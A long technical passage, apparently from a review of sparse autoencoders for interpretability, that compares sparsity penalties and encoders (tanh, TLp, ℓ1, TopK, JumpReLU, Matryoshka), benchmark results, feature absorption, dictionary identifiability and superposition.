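In this recipe the tanh penalty is close to the ℓ0 count. The columns start with a length of about 0.58, so a feature value just above the starting threshold contributes 0.99 to the penalty. The slope of the tanh there is about 2% of its slope at zero, so at the start of training most of the pressure towards sparsity has to come through the approximate gradient at the threshold.

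With λ = 20, a feature is worth activating only if it removes at least 20 from the squared error, so a feature on its own needs a value of about √20, or 4.5. With no active features, the squared error would be about n. A trained SAE should have a lower total loss than that, so L0 can be at most about n/20, which is 38 for 768 dimensions and 205 for 4,096.

Anthropic published no comparison with other methods and did not test every choice separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who are outside Anthropic, later used the recipe on toy models with known features and on Gemma-2-2B. According to an informal account of this work, the original JumpReLU method had needed about 2 billion tokens, and changing λ had little effect on L0 for roughly the first billion. With Anthropic's recipe, changing λ affected L0 much as it does under ℓ1, and training needed far fewer tokens. In a toy model, L0 tended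 to settle at the true number of active features over a range of λ, though less reliably than with ℓ1. On Gemma-2-2B, the new SAEs did better than BatchTopK at high L0 in a test of predicting labels from 16 features.

The test compared whole recipes, so it doesn't show that the tanh penalty was responsible. The much wider window is at least as plausible a cause, since it gives every threshold a signal in most batches. Anthropic also lets the approximate gradient reach all the SAE's parameters, whereas in the original method it reached only the thresholds.

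### Adding a penalty to TopK

Gao and colleagues introduced TopK to get rid of the ℓ1 penalty. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, put a penalty back, but apply it to the values before TopK selects among them. They tried two versions:

- an ℓ1 penalty on only the values that TopK discards;
- the ℓ1 norm of all the values divided by their Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. The square of this ratio is an effective number of active features, equal to m when m values are the same size and the rest are zero.

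Both penalties apply only to features that TopK selected at least once in the batch. An unselected feature gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a penalty would only push it further down. In one setting, dropping this restriction raised the number of dead features from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

The SAEs were trained on image embeddings from three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images) and two datasets, with k = 32, 64 and 128 and three runs per setting. The main measure was a monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another. The table gives the average scores for k = 64.

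| Model and dataset | TopK | With ℓ1 on discarded values | With ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| Vision transformer, Open Images | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

Reconstruction did not get worse. At k = 64, the share of variance explained stayed within 0.002 of the baseline with the ℓ1 penalty and rose by between 0.002 and 0.016 with the ratio. For CLIP on ImageNet, the SAE with k = 64 and the ℓ1 penalty had about the same monosemanticity as plain TopK with k = 32 (0.505 and 0.498) but explained 82% of the variance instead of 78%.

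The ℓ1 penalty does little harm here because it shrinks only values that TopK sets to zero anyway. A concave penalty shrinks large values less than ℓ1 does, but it would have no obvious advantage here because none of the penalized values are large. When Jacquier and colleagues also applied ℓ1 to the selected values, reconstruction worsened much faster as λ grew, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower level.

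The ratio instead concentrates each code on a few large values, so the SAE still reconstructs well if someone keeps fewer than k features after training. Plain TopK SAEs also got worse when more than k features were kept, and both penalties largely removed this problem.

These results suggest that a hard limit and a penalty can complement each other. In the earlier Othello comparison, both kinds of penalty did worse than TopK when used alone. But nobody seems to have repeated the new study on a language model. The monosemanticity score also measures similarity using the embeddings the SAE was trained on, and λ was chosen to maximise that score on validation data. A check with ImageNet's class labels supports the result for the ℓ1 penalty. For the vision transformer with k = 32, the average share of a feature's activations from its most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

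### Which method leads on which measure

*SAEBench* found no single winner among its seven methods. Matryoshka BatchTopK, which ranked first most often, trains nested dictionaries. The first few features must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. This favours general features early in the list.

The table shows the top scorers among SAEs with 65,000 directions on Gemma-2-2B. The last column comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. It gives the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise.

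| Measure | Leader | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | BatchTopK for L0 below 100 | not given |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | not audited |
| Predicting a label from one feature | Matryoshka for L0 of 40 to 200, ReLU with ℓ1 above 200 | 0.035 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity without changing others (RAVEL) | Matryoshka | 0.004 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier (SCR) | Matryoshka | 0.031 to 0.086 |
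| Damaging one classifier without damaging others (TPP) | Matryoshka | 0.083 with 50 features removed |

Two of Matryoshka's five leads, those on SCR and TPP, are weak evidence. Chanin found that scores on both metrics can fall as an SAE trains, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. On synthetic data, SCR also correlated negatively with true quality when many features were removed.

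The other leads fit the results of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. Each activation vector has 768 dimensions and is the sum of an average of 34 active features from a list of 16,384. Matryoshka recovered the features best, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, although supervised probes reached 0.97. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost equal. Matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each from what remains, had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. When the sizes of the active features varied a lot, ℓ1 SAEs recovered the directions best.

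Matryoshka's lead doesn't help much in choosing between a penalty, a threshold and a fixed count, because Matryoshka BatchTopK and plain BatchTopK limit the count in the same way and differ only in the reconstruction part of the loss. The nested loss also works with a penalty, but none of these benchmarks includes a nested SAE with a concave penalty.

Current benchmarks are also too noisy to compare similar penalty shapes. Chanin trained four close variants of Matryoshka with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. Comparing one run at a = 0.5 with one at a = 1 would probably show only noise on most of these measures.

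### Control, adaptivity and ease of tuning

A fixed count is the easiest option to control. The researcher picks k before training, and two SAEs with the same k can be compared directly. This makes BatchTopK a sensible default, especially for experiments that vary something other than k. The drawback is that the right k is usually unknown.

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the number of active features depend on the input. Its encoder uses sparsemax, which subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the results sum to 1. Scores of (2, 1.8, 0.3) become (0.6, 0.4, 0), while (2, 0.5, 0.3) becomes (1, 0, 0), so an input with one dominant score gets a single feature.

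On ImageNet, this encoder used 24 features on average. Wang and colleagues then retrained the other SAEs with k = 24 instead of the preset 32 and tested them on classifying pictures of food. BatchTopK improved in all five settings and TopK in three, so an adaptive method can help choose k for a method that fixes it. On text, Wang and colleagues report much lower reconstruction errors for their encoder than for the other methods, but they ran those methods at preset values of k and λ, so they did not compare them at equal L0. Several of the baselines' errors also fluctuate as the dictionary grows, which suggests those runs were unstable.

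JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary between inputs and the threshold vary between features. Once training ends, BatchTopK still lets the number vary but uses the same threshold for every feature. JumpReLU should therefore do better if some features are naturally weaker than others, and the probing results at high L0 are slight evidence that it does. But it needs a window width, starting thresholds and usually a way to revive dead features.

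A smooth penalty works with a plain ReLU encoder and ordinary gradients. It also lets the data influence the count, and in toy models training with ℓ1 reaches the true L0 for a wide range of λ. However, a smooth penalty is harder to tune, because L0 depends on λ, the shape parameters and the scale of the activation vectors. With a ReLU encoder, it also can't separate the threshold from the size of the feature values. Concave penalties are probably best justified today in JumpReLU SAEs, where tanh is already used.

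### A procedure for setting a and p

The formulas suggest the following procedure for choosing the shape of a TLp penalty, but nobody appears to have tested it on SAEs. The example uses an invented histogram on the scale of *SynthSAEBench*, where active features have average values of 4 to 5.

The first step is to fix the scale by multiplying the activation vectors by a constant that makes their average length √n, and holding the decoder columns at length 1. For n = 768, the target is 27.7. The vectors in *SynthSAEBench* have an average length of 28, so they need almost no rescaling.

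**2. Finding a cut-off between noise and signal.** One way is to train a pilot SAE with a weak penalty and plot a histogram of its positive feature values on a logarithmic scale. If the histogram has peaks near 0.5 and 4.5 and a valley at 1.5, the cut-off is 1.5. If the pilot used ℓ1, the sizes of the active features need refitting first, because shrinkage moves the whole histogram towards lower values.

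The scaling in step 1 provides a check on the cut-off. An activation vector of length √n typically has an overlap of size 1 with a random unit vector, so a cut-off far below 1 would let in a lot of accidental overlap.

Some histograms have no valley. In that case, one can try several cut-offs, setting all feature values below each one to zero and measuring how much worse the language model's predictions get. The threshold is then the highest cut-off that makes the predictions only slightly worse.

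**3. Put the half-count magnitude at the cut-off.** Divide the feature values by the typical strong value, 4.5, so that a typical feature adds 1 to the penalty. The cut-off becomes h = 1.5/4.5 = 1/3. Solving the half-count formula for a gives

a = h^p / (1 − 2h^p).

With p = 1, this gives a = 1, and the penalty on a feature value x is 2x/(4.5 + x). The penalty is 0.5 at the cut-off and 1 at x = 4.5.

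The formula works only if h^p is below ½. The half-count magnitude of a concave penalty is at most half the typical value, a limit that ℓ1 reaches. If the valley is above half the typical value, a learned threshold is the better tool.

**4. Choosing p.** With the half-count magnitude fixed, p can lie between about 0.63 and 1 in this example. The table compares the penalty's slope for two values of p with the slope of ℓ1 on the same scale.

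| Penalty | Near 0 | x = 0.15 | x = 1.5 | x = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| TLp, a = 1, p = 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| TLp, a = 2.45, p = 0.8 | infinite | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Lowering p to 0.8 hardly changes the slope at ordinary values and shrinks strong features slightly more. It also makes the slope infinite at zero, which makes the gradients noisy. p = 1 is therefore the natural choice for an SAE trained by gradient descent.

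**5. The sweep over λ** can start from the value given by the one-coefficient problem. With the squared error of the SAE loss, the threshold of TL1 in its continuous regime is λ/2 times the penalty's slope at zero, or λ/4.5 here, so a threshold of 1.5 requires λ = 6.75. An input of 4.5 then becomes 4.09, whereas ℓ1 with the same threshold shrinks it to 3. The output starts to jump once λ is above about 10, so a reasonable sweep is 3, 5, 7, 10 and 14. If the software averages the squared error over the 768 dimensions instead of summing it, these values have to be divided by 768.

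If λ sets the TL1 threshold at the cut-off, the threshold function is continuous when the cut-off is at least a quarter of the typical strong value and jumps when the cut-off is lower. When it jumps, a JumpReLU encoder fits the penalty better than a ReLU.

**6. Comparison at equal L0.** BatchTopK and ℓ1 SAEs should be trained on the same data, with several seeds for each method. *SAEBench* recommends covering L0 values from 20 to 200 and finds 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise between its measures. To narrow the range, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the L0 at which the decoder columns have the smallest average absolute cosine with one another, since a wrong L0 mixes features together. Counting the features that are active on more than a tenth of inputs is also worthwhile, because such features spoiled the first tanh SAEs. A fine grid for *a* is of little use given the noise in the benchmarks,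 and values of 0.5, 1 and 2 already move the half-count magnitude from 1.1 to 1.8.

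## When the dictionary has to be learned

The recovery theorem for TLp doesn't cover SAEs, which have to learn the dictionary A and compute each code in a single pass. With A fixed, the sparsest code is usually the right one. But if A is learned too, training favours whichever dictionary allows the sparsest codes, which may not be the one that produced the data.

### A sparser code from the wrong directions

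Suppose u and v are orthogonal unit vectors and v occurs only together with u, so every activation vector is either u or u + v. The dictionary {u, v} needs two active features to represent u + v. The dictionary {u, m}, where m = (u + v)/√2 is the merged direction, needs only one, with a value of √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly and use one feature for the vector u, so they differ only in the penalty on u + v.

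| Penalty | With {u, v} | With {u, m} | Ratio | Saving | {u, m} wins if u accompanies v more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 71% of the time |
| TL1, a = 1 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.71 | 0.83 | 59% |
| TL1, a = 0.1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 51% |
| ℓ0 count | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

All four penalties prefer the merged direction, and the preference grows as the penalty approaches the count.

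The last column covers the case where v sometimes occurs without u. The merged dictionary then has to write v as √2·m − u, which uses two features instead of one. If u accompanies v 65% of the time, ℓ1 selects the right dictionary, while TL1 and the count select the wrong one. An SAE with a ReLU can't use the coefficient −1, so it can't rebuild v exactly from {u, m}, which makes the merged dictionary less attractive. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring shrinkage, the limits rise to about 89% for ℓ1, 85% for TL1 with a = 1 and 83% for the count. The order stays the same, but the differences are small.

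If v never occurs alone, the data can't show whether the merged direction u + v is wrong. A network with features u and v, where v requires u, produces the same activation vectors as a network with features u and u + v that never occur together, so no penalty can distinguish the two. The reason to prefer {u, v} has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence that later layers read u in the same way whether or not v is present.

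### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this merging in practice and named it feature absorption. They first reproduced it by training an ℓ1 SAE with four features on data made from four orthogonal true features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside a more common one, the SAE's direction for the rarer feature became the sum of the two true directions, and its feature for the common one stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present.

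A single ReLU pass can produce this pattern. An encoder row equal to u − v gives 1 on the input u and 0 on u + v, so the feature for u is inactive on u + v, where the merged feature is active.

In an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, one feature looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on the word "short", but a feature for "short" does. That feature's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe. This is about a fifth of the main detector's cosine, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. To check that this component matters, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature. Deleting the feature then no longer significantly affected how the model spelled the first letter.

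They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including those with ℓ1, TopK and JumpReLU. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main detector does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes over.

The "short" case weakens the prediction, drawn from the example with u and v, that a sharper penalty should make absorption worse. Suppose v is five times as strong as u, so that the second kind of input is u + 5v. Merging now lowers the penalty by 0.90 under ℓ1, 0.99 under TL1 with a = 1 and 1 under the count. The ratios still differ a lot (1.18, 1.60 and 2), but training responds to the absolute reduction. Absorbing a weak general feature into a strong specific one therefore gives almost the same reduction under all three penalties, which fits the finding that all the common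 types of SAE show absorption.

No published experiment seems to measure absorption while varying only the sharpness of the penalty. *SAEBench* reports lower absorption for p-annealing than for the gated SAE, which is slight evidence the other way, but the two methods differ in more than the penalty.

### When related features collapse into one

The difference between penalties is much larger for another kind of merging. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, also calls it absorption, but here several specific features ("apple", "banana", "pear") collapse into one direction for the whole family. If k specific features are active, coding each of them adds λk to a loss that uses the count. Coding only the shared direction adds λ and leaves a squared error of α² for each specific feature, where α is the size of the part that sets it apart. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when λ exceeds

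α²k/(k − 1).

With k = 3 and α = 0.3, this limit is 0.135. To compare other penalties, suppose that each specific feature is the shared direction, with length 1, plus its own part of length 0.3 at right angles. The limit is then about 0.17 for TL1 with a = 1 and about 3.1 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 limit is much higher because the ℓ1 penalty on one entry of 3 is nearly as large as on three entries of 1, so merging reduces it only a little, while merging reduces the count from three to one.

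The different meaning of λ under each penalty doesn't explain the gap. At its limit, ℓ1 would remove any isolated feature smaller than about 1.6, while the count would remove only those below 0.37. Families of similar features that often fire together are therefore the clearest case where a closer approximation to the count should lose real distinctions. The calculation compares only two ways of coding the input and assumes that the members of a family are active together. Merging saves nothing when they appear separately, as words like "apple" and "banana" often do.

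Zhang looked for such family directions in real SAEs, using word families from the WordNet dictionary and randomised families as a control. Adding a family direction to a model's activations raised the scores of words for the parent category, and subtracting it lowered them. This is evidence that shared directions exist, though the family's members could also have separate features.

### Setting L0 too low

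Merging can also come from the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with TopK-style SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty to lower. In the earlier example with u and v, suppose the SAE may use only one feature per input. On an input u + v, the correct dictionary can then explain only one direction, which leaves an error of 1. Tilting the column for u slightly towards v, by an angle θ, lowers the error on u + v by about 2θ and raises the error on u alone by only about θ². For a small enough tilt, the gain outweighs the loss, however rarely u and v occur together.

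In their smallest experiment, five features are each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One of the features is positively correlated with the other four. They initialized a BatchTopK SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The columns for the other four features each gained a positive component of the correlated feature. When they made the correlation negative, this component was negative. They note that negative components could be especially confusing in language, where a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

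This can make the usual comparison of SAEs misleading. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of error against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

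Whether L0 rises or falls during training also matters. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. This is a reason to start with dense codes and make them sparser, as p-annealing and Anthropic's rising λ both do. It also suggests that too strong a penalty early in training can cause errors that weakening it later won't fix.

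For real models, nobody knows the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 directions on Gemma-2-2B and on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, predicting labels from a few features worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the average overlap between decoder columns rose sharply. From this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most published SAEs are too sparse, since values below 100 are common. In the first-letter experiments, however, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest single-feature detectors at a lower L0, 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two tests differ in that the first combines several features and the second uses a single feature per letter. Different features may also need different thresholds, since at an L0 of 750 some of the SAE's features seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

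### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong ones. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separate the two by swapping parts. They drew sparse codes with k active features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and multiplied them by a random matrix A with more columns than rows. Because they know A, they can give it to an algorithm that solves the ℓ1 problem separately for each input. They compared five ways of getting a code:

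- per-input ℓ1 minimisation with the true A;
- the same with a dictionary from classical dictionary learning, which alternates between improving the codes and improving the dictionary;
- the ordinary one-pass SAE;
- per-input ℓ1 minimisation with the SAE's dictionary;
- the same, started from the SAE's code.

The score is the average correlation between the recovered and true feature values after the best one-to-one matching, so 1 is perfect. Another test used new combinations of features: the first feature occurred only with features from one half of the list in training, and with features from the other half in the test.

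With the true dictionary, the score on familiar combinations was at least 0.95 at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. The SAEs scored about 0.15 to 0.4, and replacing their encoders with per-input minimisation hardly helped. Classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95, though only with fewer features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The SAE's dictionary columns had about the right lengths, and the error was in their directions.

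This matters for the choice of penalty because the successful method used plain ℓ1. If the true dictionary is available and the codes are sparse enough, ℓ1 already finds the features, so a penalty closer to the ℓ0 count can improve on it very little. Such a penalty would have to produce a better dictionary to be useful here.

TopK is an exception to the conclusion, at least with 100 features, because its encoder looks weaker than its dictionary. The dictionary's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and per-input minimisation with that dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the features the encoder selected were correct, and its codes levelled off at a score of 0.35 to 0.45 in a test that varied the amount of data.

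With 5,000 features, every method that had to learn a dictionary failed. The average cosine was only 0.2 to 0.35, and classical dictionary learning did no better than the SAEs. With 10 features truly active, the encoders did the following:

| Encoder | Features it activated | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.9% |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.5% |
| TopK | about 10 | 3% |

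The failure at this size probably came simply from a lack of training data. These runs used 5,000 vectors, so each of the 5,000 features was active in only about ten of them. Real SAEs train on hundreds of millions of vectors. The results with 100 features are more informative, because those runs used up to 100,000 vectors. The score for classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 over the first thousand vectors, while the SAEs barely improved and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

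Classical dictionary learning had only a small advantage on real activations. For Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 directions, a classifier trained on the codes from classical dictionary learning was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. That test contains no new combinations of concepts and no known true features, so it can't show which dictionary is closer to the true features.

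### What one pass can find

Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder does worse than minimising the objective separately for each input. It measures how strongly the activation vector overlaps with each direction, and every active feature adds a little to the overlap of all the others. Researchers call this shortfall the amortisation gap, and O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved that SAEs have one.

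A rough calculation estimates how many errors a one-pass encoder makes. Suppose 16,000 features have random directions in 2,000 dimensions, and 80 of them are active with size 1. The other active features add random noise to each feature's overlap with the input, with a standard deviation of √(80/2000), or 0.2. An active feature has an overlap of about 1 ± 0.2, and an inactive one about 0 ± 0.2. Because there are nearly 16,000 inactive features, some have larger overlaps by chance than the weakest active ones, and the 80 largest overlaps include about five wrong features. Per-input ℓ1 minimisation should make no such errors here, since it needs only about 850 dimensions according to the rule that Barin-Pacela and colleagues fitted to their experiments. Unequal feature sizes would make the one-pass encoder's task harder.

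*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which introduced the TopK encoder, has a theorem that links the encoder's success to the coherence of the learned dictionary. In a simple version of the argument, k features of equal size are active and the coherence is μ. Each active feature then has an overlap with the input of at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, and each inactive one has at most kμ, so the encoder is certain to choose correctly if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. With k = 80, that requires a coherence below 0.0063. No set of 16,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.021, so this guarantee can't apply to an SAE of that shape. The encoder may still choose correctly, because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps between features add up in the same direction.

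A one-pass encoder does much better if the matrix A is trained with it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained a compressing matrix and a TopK encoder together, with the true features as the target. Given enough dimensions for the features' sparsity, the encoder recovered them almost completely. TopK SAEs trained only on the activations recovered them partly. A language model isn't trained to make its features easy for an SAE to recover, so the first result is an upper limit for what the architecture can do.

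### Overlap in trained decoders

Measurements of trained SAE decoders usually report the typical overlap between columns, not the maximum used in the theorems. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that in standard SAEs, including TopK, the cosines between columns cluster tightly around zero. Matching-pursuit SAEs have a wider spread. They can include similar directions because once the encoder has subtracted one feature, a similar feature no longer matches what remains.

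The coherence can be high even when the overlaps between columns peak sharply at zero. A dictionary of 16,000 columns has 128 million pairs, and a single nearly parallel pair makes the coherence close to 1. For this reason, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Babel function, which adds up the overlap between one column and a group of others.

Absorption raises the dictionary's coherence. In the example with equal sizes, u and v have a cosine of 0, while u and m have a cosine of 0.71. A larger dictionary containing such a pair would fail the TLp condition with p = 1 at every value of a, even for codes with one active feature. The cosine between u and m drops to about 0.2 when v is five times as strong as u. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine to look for the right L0. This average can detect widespread mixing, but a few absorbed features among thousands would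 hardly change it. It was also nearly flat over a wide range of L0 in their tests on Gemma-2-2B, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

### Training that gets stuck, and different seeds

In the cases so far, training led to the wrong dictionary because it had a lower loss than the correct one. Training can also stop at a wrong dictionary with a higher loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies this second failure for SAEs and related methods. Its analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty and assumes that features are so rare that usually at most one is active.

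Their smallest example has two true features, e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), which occur one at a time. The SAE also has two features, but one is dead and the other responds equally to both inputs, with column (½, ½). The squared error is ½ for each input, for a total of 1. The total can't fall below 1 with only one live feature, and the dead feature gets no gradient, so training stays at this solution.

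Solutions of this kind are provably common. For every grouping of the true features that an encoder can produce, if some group has at least two features, there is a solution with nonzero error that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. Such a solution need not be a local minimum, because gradient descent changes both at once and might still escape it. Resampling dead features during training is one way to escape. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features, resampling them after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss.

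Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can reach zero error without learning any true feature. To measure how often real methods find the features, they built a benchmark with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, each active at most 1% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some encoder direction had a cosine above 0.95 with it. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka each recovered about 84% or 85%, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. The average best cosine was 0.205 for ReLU, compared with about 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions. Such a complete failure suggests poor tuning more than a problem with the ℓ1 penalty, especially since ℓ1 SAEs recovered directions well in *SynthSAEBench*.

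If many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, the random starting point can determine which one training finds. Paulo and Belrose (2026) state this result in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Keeping only the features that appear with several seeds would remove accidental solutions, but not merged directions that lower the loss. In the example where v never occurs alone, every successful run should find m, so the features would agree perfectly across seeds, but v would still be missing.

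Standard evaluations may not reveal a wrong dictionary either. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### When the right dictionary can be found

However, classical theory shows that a dictionary can be identified from data, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the codes are sparse enough and the combinations of active features are varied enough. The pair u and v violates the variety condition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's review of this literature mentions a proof that the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum of an ℓ1 problem under suitable conditions, and another that allows up to about 1/μ² active features, where μ is the coherence of the true dictionary. Ignoring constants, that allows 100 active features when μ is 0.1 but only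 two when μ is 0.7. These are local results, so an optimiser still has to start near the true dictionary.

Cui and colleagues (2025) study when SAE features are identifiable. Tang and colleagues describe that result as a set of necessary conditions for SAEs with tied weights, in which the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. Tang and colleagues' own result covers more types of SAE. It shows that the correct dictionary has an error close to zero if the SAE has at least as many features as the data and the true directions barely overlap. The bound on this error is useful only if the largest overlap is below one divided by the number of true features, or 0.001 for 1,000 features. The result shows that the correct dictionary is a good solution, but others may be equally good.

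Their remedy, feature anchoring, supplies some of the missing information by adding a loss term that pulls a few encoder and decoder directions towards known features. On the benchmark, it raised recovery of the remaining features from about 85% to 89% for BatchTopK and from 85% to 88% for TopK.

The toy experiments support a similar list of conditions. An ℓ1 SAE recovered all four features when they fired independently, and BatchTopK recovered all 50 correlated features when its L0 exactly matched the true value. In both cases the true directions were at right angles and the SAE had as many features as the data. A penalty closer to the ℓ0 count can help an SAE reach the right L0 with less shrinkage, but it can't make features fire independently or in varied combinations, since that depends on the network and the text.

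## When activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions

The recovery theorem for TLp assumes that the data have the form y = Ax plus limited noise, where x has few non-zero entries. If a network's activations don't have this form, there is no true dictionary for an SAE to find.

### The superposition hypothesis

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, their directions have to overlap. Reading one feature along its direction then also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps it. This interference stays small if few features are active at once.

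The simplest case stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, so that y = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are non-negative. When at most one feature is active, ReLU(y) returns x₁ and ReLU(−y) returns x₂. Errors occur only when both are active. If each feature is independently active with probability p, this happens with probability p², so errors become rare as p falls. A linear decoder does much worse, explaining at most half of each feature's variance according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

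Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove that sparsity makes overlap worthwhile in a simple model. Their autoencoder compresses n features, each active with probability p, into d dimensions, and its decoder raises each output to an odd power m. They measure how much it reduces the squared error compared with always outputting zero. If every feature has its own dimension, or if the decoder is linear, the reduction is of order pd. With overlapping directions it can reach order pd^m, provided that p is below about d^(−m). For d = 10 and m = 3, the reduction is about 100 times as large, ignoring constants, but each feature can be active on only about one input in a thousand. The construction then shares ten dimensions among up to 1,000 features, of which about one is active at a time. For denser inputs the upper and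 lower bounds don't meet, so we can conclude little from this result about codes with 80 active features.

Compressed sensing also uses the equation y = Ax with a sparse x, where y is a set of measurements. Here the measurements are the layer's activations. For suitable random matrices, sparse optimisation can recover s active features out of N if the layer has on the order of s·log(N/s) dimensions. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs roughly s² dimensions. With s = 80 and N = 16,000, these are about 420 and 6,400. Ignoring constants, a layer with 2,000 dimensions could therefore encode features that ℓ1 minimisation can recover but no single linear map can. This gave reason to hope that sparse coding would recover a network's features.

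### Features that vary along a curve

The hypothesis gives each feature one direction, along which it can only get stronger or weaker, and this is an awkward way to store a day of the week or a colour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran sentences through Llama 3.1 8B in which only one such quantity varied, and plotted the activation vectors of layer 19 along their main directions of variation. The days of the week lay on a loop and the colours on a curved surface. When they moved an activation vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's next words also changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the shape.

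These curves and surfaces are called manifolds. The new model replaces the sum of scaled directions with a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. The old model is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

An SAE can still reconstruct a circle, but the ℓ0 count then depends on how the dictionary's directions divide it. If feature values can't be negative, four directions spaced 90° apart are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The table compares this dictionary with dictionaries of 12 and 100 evenly spaced directions, with results averaged over the circle.

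| Dictionary | Active features | ℓ1 penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 directions | 2 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 12 directions, using both neighbours | 2 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 12 directions, using only the nearest | 1 | 0.99 | 0.023 |
| 100 directions, using only the nearest | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

With an ℓ1 penalty, 12 directions give a lower loss than four at any λ, because they reconstruct the circle exactly with a smaller penalty. With an ℓ0 penalty, 12 separate detectors give a lower loss than the four directions once λ is above 0.023, and 100 detectors do so once λ is above 0.0003. Only the size of the dictionary limits how finely the SAE divides the circle. An L0 of 1 then means that each point has a detector nearby, even though the plane has two dimensions and the circle may be a single concept.

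Bhalla and colleagues distinguish this tiling from capture, in which one small group of features reconstructs every point of the manifold. The group can be as small as the number of dimensions the manifold spans, such as two for a circle. If feature values must be non-negative, capturing a circle with two features requires an offset that keeps both coordinates positive, so both features are active at every point on the circle. Tiling takes two forms: shattering, in which different features cover separate stretches of the curve, and dilution, in which many partly redundant features overlap.

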